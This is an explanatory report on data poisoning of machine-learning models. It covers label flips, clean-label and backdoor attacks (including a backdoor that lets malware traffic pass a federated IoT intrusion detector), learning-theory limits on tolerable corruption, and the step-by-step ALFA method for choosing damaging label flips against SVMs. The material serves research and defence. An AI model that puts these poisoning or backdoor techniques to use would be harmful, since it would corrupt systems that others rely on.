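# Data poisoning and tolerance of bad training data: label flips, concept drift and outliers in centralised learning

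## What data poisoning is and how it differs from ordinary error

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. An attacker who can supply some of the data does not need to break into anything, and many models learn from data that strangers supply. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cina, Grosse and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that floods an email user with spam containing a competitor's name. The user's spam filter keeps learning from incoming mail, so it comes to treat the name as a sign of spam and sends the competitor's genuine offers to the spam folder.

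Training data also goes wrong without an attacker. Annotators make mistakes, sensors fail, and the world changes after data collection ends. Researchers have long studied such problems (Angluin and Laird proposed the standard model of random label errors in 1988) and have built many training methods that tolerate them. These methods do not necessarily work against people who corrupt data on purpose.

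### Training, and what one bad label can do

In supervised learning, a training algorithm receives examples that each pair an input with the right answer, called its label. The measured properties of the input are its features. A spam filter might use one feature, the number of links in a message, and be trained on six messages. The messages with 0, 1 and 2 links are labelled "legitimate", and those with 6, 7 and 8 links are labelled "spam". Training sets a threshold, and the filter classifies any message with more links than that as spam.

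The algorithm chooses a threshold by comparing how badly each candidate performs, which is measured by a loss. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) treats learning as a search for the candidate with the lowest average loss on the training examples. In the six-message case, every threshold from 2 to just under 6 has a loss of zero. Suppose the algorithm takes the middle of that range, 4. This is the decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to the other. With two features the boundary would be a line, and with thousands it would be a high-dimensional surface.

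A label flip replaces an example's correct label with a wrong one and leaves the example itself unchanged. If the 8-link spam message is relabelled "legitimate", thresholds between 2 and 6 still do best, with one mistake where all others make two or more, so the boundary stays at 4. If the 6-link message is flipped instead, a threshold between 6 and 7 fits the corrupted data perfectly. The boundary then moves to 6.5, and spam with 5 or 6 links gets through. The noise rate, the fraction of labels that are wrong, is one in six in both cases. Four of the six possible flips leave the old threshold of 4 among the best, so a random flip will often do no harm, but an attacker would pick one of the other two.

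Real classifiers can be about as sensitive. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) reports a case in which relabelling two training images as the digit 4 changed the prediction for one chosen test image to a 4.

### Learning only what is normal

Supervised learning needs examples of every class, but security work often lacks examples of the class it needs to detect, such as next year's malware. Anomaly detection avoids this problem by modelling only normal data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point x with low probability density under the distribution of normal data, meaning p⁺(x) ≤ τ for some small threshold τ. In practice p⁺ is unknown, so the detector estimates it from data its operator believes to be normal.

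*DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) presents a detector of this kind for the Internet of Things (IoT), the cameras, smart plugs and kettles that connect to a home network. A security gateway, which is also the home's router, turns each network packet into a symbol based on seven properties, such as direction, length and protocol. A neural network then estimates the probability of each symbol given the 20 before it. A packet with a probability under 0.01 counts as anomalous, and the gateway raises an alarm when more than half the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous. It uses a window because harmless packets can also get low probabilities. In one trace from a smart plug, a benign packet had a probability below one in a million because it came right after malicious packets, which had probabilities below one in ten thousand. With these settings, the system flagged 95.6% of the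 traffic windows from devices infected with the Mirai malware and raised no false alarms during a week in real homes.

This procedure uses no attack labels, but it implicitly labels everything in the training data "normal". An attacker who gets malicious traffic into that data has in effect flipped its label. DÏoT's designers assumed that devices leave the factory clean and that attackers need some time to find a way in, so the detector can learn from benign traffic first. For two smart plugs, under 25 hours of data was enough to eliminate false alarms, which makes the assumption reasonable for the first model. The assumption is less safe for later models, because the gateways retrain regularly on newer traffic.

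### One pool of data, or many

Centralised learning means training one model on data collected in one place. Whoever runs the training can inspect every example, compare it with the rest, and remove or relabel any that seem suspicious, which is called sanitisation. The data is still vulnerable at its source. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) points out that much of the material in large data sets comes from anonymous, unverified sources on the web. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and a stranger can buy an expired domain on the list and change what it serves. The US National Security Agency and partner agencies, in *AI Data Security* (2025), estimate that gaining enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one collection.

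Federated learning leaves the data where it is. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes it as a set of clients jointly training a model by exchanging model updates with a server that combines them. In DÏoT the clients are the gateways. Gateway i trains the current model on its own sᵢ samples and sends back the resulting weights Wᵢ. The server computes the average G = Σ (sᵢ/s)·Wᵢ, where s is the total number of samples, and returns G to every gateway for the next round. Households keep their traffic private, and the loss of accuracy is small. Nguyen and colleagues measured 95.60% detection with centralised training and 94.07% with the same data split among 15 clients, with no false alarms in either case. However, security is weaker because the server never receives the training examples and so cannot sanitise them. A malicious client can train on any data it chooses, which is data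 poisoning, or skip the training and send a doctored update, which NIST calls model poisoning. On the other hand, as Goldblum and colleagues note, each client holds only a small part of the data.

### Three questions about a corrupted example

Surveys classify poisoning along many axes, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses seven. The three most useful questions for comparing poisoning with accidental error are what changed, who chose the change, and what damage they wanted to cause.

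An attacker may change the label, the sample or both. Changing the sample while its label still looks right to a human reader is called clean-label poisoning. An attacker can also change the order in which the training algorithm receives the examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed only this order, so checking the data set for bad examples would find nothing. The order matters because neural networks learn in small steps, each computed from a few examples. A single pass through the data in an order chosen by the attacker could slow learning or wipe out all earlier progress, and the same technique could make a model learn behaviour of the attacker's choosing.

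Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise in two ways. A poisoner picks which examples to corrupt, whereas under noise a random process determines which examples are open to corruption. A poisoner also works within a budget fixed in advance, say 1% of the data, while the amount of noise is not fixed beforehand. The six-message filter shows why the choice of target matters so much, since the budget was one label in both cases and only the target differed. Theorists also study mixtures, in which a random process determines which examples can be corrupted and an adversary decides what to do with each.

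Damage comes in three forms, and Cina and colleagues illustrate them with a classifier that tells dogs from parrots:

- General error. The attacker flips labels on both sides, the whole boundary tilts, and accuracy falls on dogs and parrots at large.
- Errors on chosen inputs. The boundary stays put almost everywhere but bulges around one particular dog, which the model now classifies as a parrot. A loan applicant who poisons a bank's training data so that the model approves that one application wants this kind of damage.
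- A backdoor. The attacker puts a yellow sticker, the trigger, on a small share of the training images and labels them all "parrot". The model then works normally until someone shows it a dog with a yellow sticker.

A victim who measures accuracy on clean test data will see only general error. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a successful backdoor as one whose trigger works while performance on ordinary inputs barely changes. The idea applies to anomaly detection with a small change. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System* (2020), Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues attacked the detector DÏoT, and the backdoor was a pattern of malware traffic that the poisoned detector accepted as normal.

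Their paper also lists three ways earlier attackers poisoned centralised training: changing labels, feeding in synthetic inputs that produce a slow drift, and adding noise to samples before feature extraction. These three methods, together with outliers, fit the three questions as follows.

| Kind of corruption | What changes | Who may choose the change | Damage an attacker may want |
|---|---|---|---|
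| Label flip | The label | Chance (a careless annotator) or an adversary | General error, errors on chosen inputs, or a backdoor |
| Injected sample noise | The sample | Chance (a failing sensor) or an adversary | General error, or features too muddled to catch a particular attack |
| Slow drift | The samples, and what arrives when | The changing world or an adversary | Acceptance of chosen inputs that the model used to reject |
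| Outlier | Possibly nothing | Chance, an adversary or nobody | Possibly none |

The first three rows all have an innocent version and a hostile one, and the data alone may not show which is which. Drift is the clearest case. Concept drift is change over time in the distribution that a model is meant to learn, and any model in long service has to follow it. In adversarial drift, an attacker imitates this change through the data fed to a model that keeps learning. *AI Data Security* offers operators the rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be natural, while abrupt and dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This rule will catch a careless attacker but not a patient one who changes the data slowly. It can also mistake innocent change for an attack, since the same guidance lists among the innocent causes of drift a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which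 is an abrupt change.

### Outliers that are not poison, and poison that is not an outlier

The last row of the table is odd because "outlier" describes where an example lies rather than how it got there. An outlier is an example far from most of the data by some stated measure. Many defences against poisoning nevertheless work by removing outliers. The argument for this, as Cina and colleagues explain it, is that a poisoned example has to differ a good deal from the honest examples of its class to move the decision boundary.

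In a data set of cancer patients, a person who survived far longer than anyone else with the same diagnosis is an outlier, but the record may be correct. Ruff and colleagues cite very long survivors as anomalies that may lead to new insights. If the record is correct, a filter that deletes it makes the data worse, and a model trained on the remaining records will never learn that such survival happens. Someone has to check the patient's file to tell whether the record is correct, a typing error or a forgery, because the number alone doesn't distinguish them.

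Poisoned data can also be correctly labelled. Khaddaj and colleagues planted a backdoor in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures without changing any labels. A cat in a hat is unusual but possible, and the label "cat" is still correct. Models trained on these pictures were nevertheless more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. The researchers concede that the pasted images were only somewhat realistic, and better editing would make them harder to spot. They also argue that, however good the editing, no test can separate a planted feature from a natural one without some assumption about what clean data looks like or about the attack. Ordinary training data already contains features that act as triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can push an ImageNet classifier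 towards the answer "tennis ball", even though nobody planted that feature.

Cina and colleagues describe a trade-off between an attack's strength and its stealth, in which smaller changes to the poisoned samples escape an outlier filter but also affect the model less. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) identifies a related difficulty for attackers who want the labels to look right. If the model can classify a poisoned picture from its ordinary content, it is unlikely to learn the trigger, so the attacker must make that content harder to use. An outlier filter can therefore help by making an attack harder, even where it cannot rule the attack out.

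### The suggestion of 2020

After their attack on DÏoT got past the federated defences they tried, Nguyen and colleagues listed some directions for future defences. One was to filter or tolerate poisoned data at the security gateways, which fully control their own training data, although the server has no control over it. They proposed looking at methods from centralised learning that tolerate noisy training data or limit the effect of outliers, but did not test them.

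Existing methods for tolerating bad training data are attractive because a gateway could run them without sending anyone's traffic elsewhere. The outlier technique that the paper cites was designed with the poisoning of anomaly detectors in mind. The noise-tolerant methods, however, come from work on wrong labels, which usually assumes that errors are random, and DÏoT's training data has no labels beyond an implicit "normal". An attacker can also choose errors that would rarely occur by chance, as with the 6-link message. It is unclear whether a method designed for accidental errors can withstand an attacker who knows it is in use.

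## How much corrupted data a learner can survive

Learning theorists have worked out how much corruption any training algorithm could tolerate, however much data it gets. The limit depends heavily on whether the errors are random or chosen by an adversary. With enough examples, a learner can tolerate random flips in 49% of the labels. But no algorithm that outputs a fixed rule can guarantee an error below 5% if an adversary controls 5% of the examples.

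These results use a framework Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. Examples arrive independently from some distribution D, and a true rule c labels each one. The learner sees the labelled examples and outputs a rule h. The error of h is the probability that h and c disagree about a fresh example from D. Any learner can draw an unrepresentative sample, so the framework requires only that h be probably approximately correct (PAC), meaning that its error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) illustrates this with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers on sight. If the official should be right at least 80% of the time, and the service wants to be 98% sure that one training period will be enough, then ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.02.

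The learner trains on corrupted data, but its goal is still to find a rule that matches c on clean examples.

### Five models of corruption

The standard models run from careless to hostile. In each of them η is the noise rate.

- Random classification noise. The source draws an honest example from D and flips its label with probability η, where η is below one half. Each flip is independent of the others and of the example. There is no adversary.
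- Class-conditional noise. Chance still flips the labels, but at one rate for true positives and another for true negatives. The official might overlook smugglers more often than accuse honest travellers. Theorists usually require the two rates to add up to less than 1, so one of them may exceed one half.
- Instance-dependent noise. The probability of a flip, η(x), varies with the example x, as it would if people mislabelled borderline cases most often. In the version known as Massart noise, η(x) stays below some bound under one half for every x.
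- Malicious error. Valiant introduced this model in 1985. For each example a coin lands heads with probability η. On tails the learner gets an honest example. On heads an adversary supplies any example with any label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the true rule, the distribution and the learner's current internal state. The adversary cannot choose when the coin lands heads, and cannot see honest examples that have yet to arrive.
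- Nasty noise. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, let the adversary look at the whole clean sample of m examples first, remove whichever ones they like, and put the same number of invented examples in their place. The number of replacements must follow a binomial distribution with parameters m and η, so it averages ηm.

Diochnos classes nasty noise as poisoning because the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, up to a budget. He also describes an intermediate case, malicious classification noise, in which examples are selected at random, as in malicious error, but the adversary can change only their labels.

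### Random flips cost examples, not accuracy

Suppose a rule has true error R. Under random classification noise it disagrees with a training label in two situations. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the rule is right and the label is flipped, which has probability η(1 − R). The total is

η + (1 − 2η)R.

The true rule has R = 0, so it disagrees with a fraction η of the labels on average. Every other rule disagrees more often, and the worse the rule, the more it disagrees. Noise therefore narrows the gaps between the rules' disagreement rates but doesn't change their order, so a learner can still pick the rule with the fewest disagreements.

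The squeezing makes the differences harder to measure. A rule with an error of ε or more disagrees at least ε(1 − 2η) more often than the true rule, so the learner needs enough examples to estimate every candidate's disagreement rate to within half that gap. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true average, gives a sufficient number. For N candidate rules and a known upper bound η_b on the noise rate, Angluin and Laird's result is

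m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η_b)²).

With 1,000 candidate rules and both ε and δ set to 0.05, the formula requires about 13,000 examples if the noise rate is at most 10%, 24,000 at 20%, 212,000 at 40% and 21 million at 49%. Each halving of the distance to one half quadruples the number. These figures are higher than necessary, since Philip Laird had already calculated a better bound in 1987 that grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε², but some growth near one half is unavoidable. The textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* explains that the labels carry less information as the noise rate rises and are completely random at exactly one half.

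The learner does not need to know the noise rate. The true rule disagrees with a fraction η of the labels, and no other rule does better on average, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates η. Angluin and Laird guess an upper bound of 1/4, then 3/8, then 7/16, drawing a larger sample each time, and stop when the lowest observed rate is safely below the guess. Diochnos adds a guarantee, not stated in their paper, that the final bound is at least a quarter as far from one half as the true rate is. By the formula above, not knowing the noise rate therefore multiplies the required number of examples by at most 16.

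However, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take far too long. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-hard even for rules as simple as "these features must all be present", so no fast method is likely to exist for it. Some faster methods are fragile. One classic algorithm for such rules starts by requiring every feature and drops any feature that is missing from a positive example. A single negative example mislabelled as positive can make it drop nearly every feature. *Learning in the Presence of Noise* proposes dropping a feature only on the basis of frequencies in a large sample. Any algorithm that works purely from such frequencies can be adapted to random classification noise at any rate below one half and still run efficiently.

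Even random label errors can mislead a learner if some inputs are mislabelled more often than others. Angluin and Laird give an example with two possible inputs, a with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.9, both truly positive. Labels for a are wrong 60% of the time and labels for b 48% of the time, so 49.2% of all labels are wrong. The true rule disagrees with those 49.2%, while the rule "only b is positive" disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that minimises disagreements will choose the wrong rule. The Massart condition excludes this case because it requires the correct label to be more likely than the wrong one for every input. Class-conditional noise can also mislead a learner. If 60% of true positives and 10% of true negatives have flipped labels, the rule that best fits the labels may call everything negative, although a learner that knows the two rates can correct its loss for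 them.

### The same 20%, scattered or aimed

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label is positive from 0.5 upward. The learner has to find the threshold. If it picks t, it mislabels the inputs between t and 0.5, so its true error is |t − 0.5|.

If 20% of the labels are flipped at random, then by the formula above a threshold t disagrees with a fraction 0.2 + 0.6|t − 0.5| of the labels. The true threshold, 0.5, disagrees with 20% of them, a threshold of 0.6 with 26%, and a threshold of 0.7 with 32%. With enough examples the learner settles on 0.5, and its rule is almost perfect even though one label in five is wrong.

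An adversary could instead flip every label between 0.5 and 0.7, which also corrupts 20% of the data. Every point below 0.7 is then labelled negative and every point above it positive, so a threshold of 0.7 fits all the labels, while the true threshold disagrees with 20% of them. The learner chooses 0.7 and misclassifies one fresh example in five. More data will only make its estimate of 0.7 more precise. The lowest disagreement rate, which measured the noise when the flips were random, is now zero. An honest source with a true threshold of 0.7 would have produced the same data set, so the victim cannot detect the attack from the data alone. They would need outside information, such as a trusted person's labels for some points between 0.5 and 0.7.

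The adversary can double the error by no longer making all the corrupted labels fit a single threshold. Flipping slightly more than half the labels between 0.5 and 0.9, evenly spread, corrupts slightly more than 20% of the data. Most labels in that range are now negative, so the best-fitting threshold is 0.9, with an error of 40%. Nearly 20% of the labels disagree with it, but they look like labels from a region where the right answer is hard to tell. Diochnos proves a result of this kind for rules on strings of bits whose answer depends only on how many bits are 1. An adversary who can flip just over ε/2 of the labels can force a learner that minimises disagreements to an error of at least ε. Flipping little more than 2.5% of the labels is therefore enough to force an error of 5%.

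Suppose instead that the 20% of labels the adversary may change are picked at random. Only a fifth of the points between 0.5 and 0.7 are then open to corruption. If the adversary flips all of those and only those, the true threshold disagrees with 4% of the labels and 0.7 disagrees with 16%, so the attack fails. Robert Sloan proved that this holds in general, and Diochnos sets out the argument. If the adversary flips every label it may change, the result is ordinary random noise. For each label it leaves alone instead, the true rule agrees with one more label, and no other rule can gain more than one. The true rule's lead therefore never shrinks, so the sample size that is enough for random noise is also enough against an adversary who can change only labels and cannot choose the targets.

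### The limit for forged examples

An adversary who can invent whole examples regains most of that choice. The coin still determines when the adversary can corrupt the data, but the forgeries can all go in one place. Kearns and Li proved in the late 1980s that a learner can therefore tolerate only a low noise rate, using what they call the method of induced distributions. The method constructs two situations with different true rules in which the corrupted data looks the same. Their proof uses four points and separate sources of positive and negative examples, while the version in Diochnos needs only two points and one source.

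Call the points u and v, and let D produce v with probability ε and u with probability 1 − ε. Both candidate rules label u positive. Rule c₁ labels v positive and rule c₂ labels it negative. A fixed rule that gets v wrong has an error of at least ε, which already misses the target. Whenever the coin lands heads, the adversary sends v with the wrong label. The learner then sees

- u, labelled positive, with probability (1 − η)(1 − ε);
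- v with its correct label, with probability (1 − η)ε;
- v with its wrong label, with probability η.

If (1 − η)ε = η, the two labels for v are equally common. Solving for η gives

η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this rate the learner receives the same distribution of examples whether c₁ or c₂ is true. An algorithm that usually labels v correctly when one is true must therefore label it incorrectly just as often when the other is true. At higher rates the adversary can run the same attack by passing on genuine examples on its extra turns, so no algorithm can meet the target at any rate of ε/(1 + ε) or higher.

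For an error below 5%, the malicious rate must therefore be under 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. At that critical rate, an average of 100 out of 2,100 examples are forged. The 2,000 honest examples are 1,900 copies of u and 100 of v, and the forgeries add 100 copies of v with the opposite label. Collecting 2.1 million examples multiplies all these numbers by a thousand, so the learner still can't tell which label of v is correct. An error below 1% requires a malicious rate under 0.99%.

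Kearns and Li also showed that the limit is roughly right. If the malicious rate η is below ε/4, any rule that agrees with all but a fraction ε/2 of a large enough sample will probably have error at most ε. Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements does better, with an error of about η/(1 − η), which is the Kearns–Li limit rearranged (Blanc, 2026, *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*).

Another theorem in the same paper is relevant to anomaly detection because it covers learners that see only positive examples. Suppose there are t rare kinds of input, all but one of them genuinely positive, and the adversary forges the remaining kind. The honest source spreads a total probability of ε over the t − 1 genuine kinds, so the forged kind only has to be as common as any one of them to blend in. The tolerable malicious rate falls from about ε to less than ε/(t − 1). For Diochnos's family of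 rules on strings of 20 bits and an error of 5%, that is under 0.27%. A learner that also sees negative examples can tolerate a rate proportional to ε, whatever the length of the string. The IoT detector DÏoT also learns only from traffic presumed normal. The figures do not apply to it, because it estimates probabilities rather than a yes-or-no rule, but it faces the same difficulty. A household device has many rare but legitimate kinds of behaviour, and forged traffic need only be as common as one of them.

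### What choosing the targets adds

Nasty noise lets the adversary both forge examples and choose which ones to replace. Bshouty and colleagues proved that no algorithm can achieve an error below 2η under this noise, and that a reasonable number of examples is enough for any error above 2η if the class of rules has finite VC dimension (a measure of its flexibility). The factor of two comes from the trick with the labels between 0.5 and 0.9. If two rules differ on a region of probability 2η, the adversary can make half the labels there wrong, so that the data fits both rules equally well. An error of 5% therefore requires a nasty noise rate of at most 2.5%.

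That result doesn't account for computing time. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) find that requiring algorithms to run efficiently can widen the gap, depending on whether the learner must work for every distribution D or only for one.

If a learner must work for every distribution D, any class of rules that is efficiently learnable at a given rate of malicious noise is also efficiently learnable at the same rate of nasty noise. A nasty adversary's main extra power is to remove honest examples. The effect resembles a change in D, which a learner built for every distribution can handle with some loss of accuracy. The 2025 preprint gives an error of 1.01ε instead of ε, but this is hard to reconcile with the older limits. At a noise rate η of 5%, a learner can get its error down to about 5.3% under malicious noise, but no lower than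 10% under nasty noise. Blanc restates the result in 2026 with a larger loss, so that an error of τ under malicious noise becomes about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. This gives exactly 10% in the example above, and Blanc proves that no general conversion can improve on the formula.

For a single fixed distribution, the gap between the malicious and nasty noise rates that an efficient algorithm can tolerate can be arbitrarily large. For any chosen factor, such as a thousand or a million, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn accurately at some malicious rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy at a nasty rate lower by that factor. The result assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which much of cryptography relies on).

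In the construction, some examples give the bits of a coded key, with many copies of each bit, and the labels of the other examples look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary cannot remove the honest copies of a bit, only add contradictory ones. The learner detects the contradiction, treats the bit as missing, and can still recover a short list of possible keys to test. A nasty adversary can replace the honest copies, which changes the bit without leaving a contradiction. Because the code uses few 1s, this adversary can turn every 1 into a 0 with little corruption, leaving the same row of zeros for every key.

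Blanc and colleagues show that the gap between malicious and nasty adversaries is at most a factor of about two for the many learning algorithms that let an example appearing with both labels cancel out. A malicious adversary can imitate a nasty one by using one forgery to cancel an honest example and another to insert the false one. The researchers call their class of rules artificial and leave open whether any natural class behaves this way. Still, the proof gives defenders a reason to examine contradictory labels before discarding them, since they can show where an attacker has tampered with the data.

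### Are the limits too pessimistic?

Few real data sets resemble the one in the Kearns–Li proof, which has two possible inputs, one with a probability of exactly ε. Diochnos calls it a weak spot of distribution-free theory that an algorithm counts as a failure if it fails on one contrived distribution. Kearns and Li replied to a related complaint, that real errors are milder than an adversary's. They wanted algorithms that assume nothing about the distribution, and thought it odd to then assume that the errors have some convenient form. They noted that failing hardware can corrupt data in highly unpredictable ways.

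The older limits apply to rules that give a fixed answer for each input, and they depend on a contrived distribution with a "heavy" point like v that appears repeatedly. A rule that answers "positive" for v with probability one half is wrong only half the time, whichever world it is in. Blanc proves that a learner allowed to randomise its answers can always halve the malicious-error limit, to ½·η/(1 − η), which earlier work had shown to be the best possible. Under nasty noise the limit drops from 2η to 1.5η, or to η if the learner knows the distribution. A clean sample of unlabelled examples can replace that knowledge, so trustworthy inputs are useful even without trustworthy labels. If the data has no heavy points, fixed rules can do about as well.

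The following rates are the ones at which an error of 5% goes out of reach in the worst case.

| Corruption | Fixed answers | Answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, or hostile flips at places chosen by a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Malicious error | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Nasty noise, distribution unknown | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Nasty noise, distribution known | 2.5% | 5% |

So the objection changes the limit by a factor of about two, which is far too little to close the gap between forged examples and random flips. The limit still holds in the threshold example, which has no heavy points. With 20% forged examples, an adversary can make true thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75 produce identical data. The learner's best choice is the midpoint, 0.625. It is wrong on 12.5% of inputs in either case, which equals Blanc's ½·η/(1 − η).

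No real attacker knows all of the true rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but the attack on the threshold needs little of this knowledge. Suppose the attacker misjudges the boundary and flips the labels between 0.55 and 0.75. The best-fitting threshold is now 0.75, since it disagrees with only the 5% of points between 0.5 and 0.55. The attack is somewhat easier to detect, but the error is 25%, more than before.

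These limits can be too optimistic for security because they concern average error. Kearns and Li point out that a learner may in effect ignore very unlikely inputs, since these add almost nothing to the average, but an attacker may care only about those inputs. If one kind of malicious traffic makes up 0.1% of a detector's input, a detector that misses all of it can still have an error well below 5%. Substituting 0.1% for ε in the two-point argument shows that forging about one example in a thousand is enough to make the correct label for that traffic impossible to determine. A backdoor takes even fewer forged examples, because its trigger never occurs in honest data, so no honest example contradicts them.

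## Label flips chosen by an attacker

In the threshold example, the attacker could easily see which labels to flip because the data lay on a line and the attacker knew where the boundary was. Real training sets have dozens or thousands of features, so an attacker who can change 20 labels out of 300 has to work out which 20 will do the most damage. Much of the early research on this problem studied attacks on the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier of the time. It found that well-chosen flips usually do far more harm than the same number of random ones, and that they defeat a correction designed for random flips. Some later defences come with proofs, but on image tasks with ten classes the proofs only cover attacks that flip about 1% of the labels, while published attacks often flip 10% or 20%.

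### Support vector machines

A linear SVM computes a score f(x) = w·x + b from the features x, and the sign of the score gives the class, +1 or −1. Training picks the weights w and the offset b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)).

The terms in the sum are hinge losses. An example's loss is zero if its score is on the correct side of zero and at least 1 away from it. Otherwise, the loss grows in proportion to the shortfall. Minimising ½‖w‖² widens the margin, which is the gap between the classes, and the constant C sets how much weight the losses get relative to the margin.

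In the earlier spam filter example, the three legitimate messages have 0, 1 and 2 links and the three spam messages have 6, 7 and 8. An SVM with C = 1 scores each message by halving its number of links and subtracting 2, which puts the boundary at 4 links. Only the support vectors, the messages with 2 and 6 links at the edges of the margin, determine this result, so deleting the other four messages would not change it.

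If an attacker flips the label of the 6-link message, the boundary moves to somewhere between 6 and 7. If the attacker flips the 8-link message instead, the boundary moves to 4.5. That second flip had no effect under the 0-1 loss. But the hinge loss on a mislabelled example grows the further it lies on the wrong side, so even a distant flip affects where the boundary falls.

SVMs can also draw curved boundaries. Training needs only a measure of similarity K(x, x′) between each pair of examples, called a kernel. The score becomes

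f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

where the weight αᵢ lies between 0 and C and is zero for every example that is not a support vector. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which falls off quickly with distance. Each support vector then mainly shapes the boundary in its own neighbourhood.

### The attacker's two-level problem

Suppose the attacker knows the training data and the training algorithm, and can change at most L labels. Write y for the correct labels and z for the labels after the attack. The attacker's problem is to

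- choose z to maximise the loss of f_z on correctly labelled data,
- where f_z is the SVM that the victim gets by training on z,
- and z differs from y in at most L places.

Choosing which labels to flip is a two-level optimisation problem, because the attacker's objective depends on the result of the victim's training, which is itself an optimisation problem. Evaluating a single set of flips requires training an SVM. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) note in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* that finding the best set is NP-hard.

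Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried an exhaustive search for the most damaging way to flip 20 labels out of 300. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and they stopped the program after a month on a 12-core workstation. Ranking the flips by their effect on the current classifier doesn't solve the problem either, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore the effect of all the others.

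Attackers therefore use approximations. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) generated many candidate sets of flips, trained an SVM on each, and kept the set that caused the most errors. They were more likely to flip examples that an SVM trained on clean data classified confidently, since a false label there forces a larger change. They also drew a random boundary and favoured flips consistent with it, so that the false labels would all push the SVM the same way.

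Xiao, Xiao and Eckert replaced the two-level problem with an easier one in their attack, ALFA. They looked for false labels that have a high loss under the clean SVM but a low loss under the poisoned one, which means that the victim's training has adapted to them. ALFA works as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data and record the loss of every example, once with its correct label and once with the opposite label.
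2. Put both versions of every example in one pool, with weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 for each pair. The total weight on false labels cannot exceed the budget.
3. Holding the SVM fixed, shift weight to the versions whose loss is lowest compared with their loss under the clean SVM.
4. Holding the weights fixed, retrain the SVM on the weighted pool, and repeat from step 3 until nothing changes.
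5. Flip the labels whose false versions ended up with the most weight.

Step 3 is a linear program and step 4 is a quadratic program, and standard software solves both quickly. ALFA usually converged after five to ten rounds and took about three seconds on 300 examples.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later revised the 2011 attack to rotate the boundary as far as possible, and added two new methods. The first treats the labels as continuous numbers, follows the gradient of the victim's loss, and rounds the result to actual flips. The second, correlated clusters, builds groups of flips one change at a time and keeps the groups that do the most harm together. Correlated clusters was often the most damaging attack, but it also needed much more computing time.

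### Chosen flips against random ones

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert first tested ALFA on artificial data with two features, flipping 20 of 100 training labels. Where the true boundary was a straight line, a linear SVM had an error of 1.8% with clean labels, 1.9% with random flips and 21.8% with ALFA's flips. Where the boundary was a parabola, an RBF SVM's error rose from 5.1% with clean labels to 9.4% with random flips and 40.8% with ALFA's.

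They then took ten public data sets and measured how many labels an attacker must flip to raise the error on balanced test data to 50%, the same as random guessing. They also tried two simple rules. Nearest-first flips the examples closest to the boundary, as a careless annotator might, and furthest-first flips the most clear-cut examples. The figures below are averages over the ten data sets, with 200 training examples each.

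| Which labels change | Flips needed, linear SVM | Flips needed, RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the boundary | 71% | 63% |
| Random | 42% | 27% |
| Furthest from the boundary | 28% | 17% |
| ALFA's choice | 27% | 11% |

On average, ALFA needs well under half as many flips as random flipping when the SVM has an RBF kernel, but with a linear SVM it is hardly better than furthest-first, which requires no optimisation. Choosing the flips gave the attacker no advantage on a data set of DNA sequences, where a linear SVM reached 50% error after 42.5% random flips and 44.2% ALFA flips.

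Flips near the boundary do the least damage, although the flip nearest the boundary did the most in the six-message filter, which had only one spam message in that region. In a larger data set, correctly labelled neighbours offset most of the effect of such a flip, and the two classes often overlap there anyway.

Some of the RBF figures are less alarming than they look. On a forest-cover data set, ALFA needed to flip only 2.2% of the labels to reach 50% error, but the error was above 35% before any were flipped. The training sets were also tiny, and the fraction of flips needed against RBF SVMs rose with training set size. On a data set of seismic signals, it rose from 4.3% of 100 examples to 7.4% of 200 and 9.6% of 300. For linear SVMs, it stayed roughly constant. The results therefore don't show how an RBF model trained on a million examples would fare.

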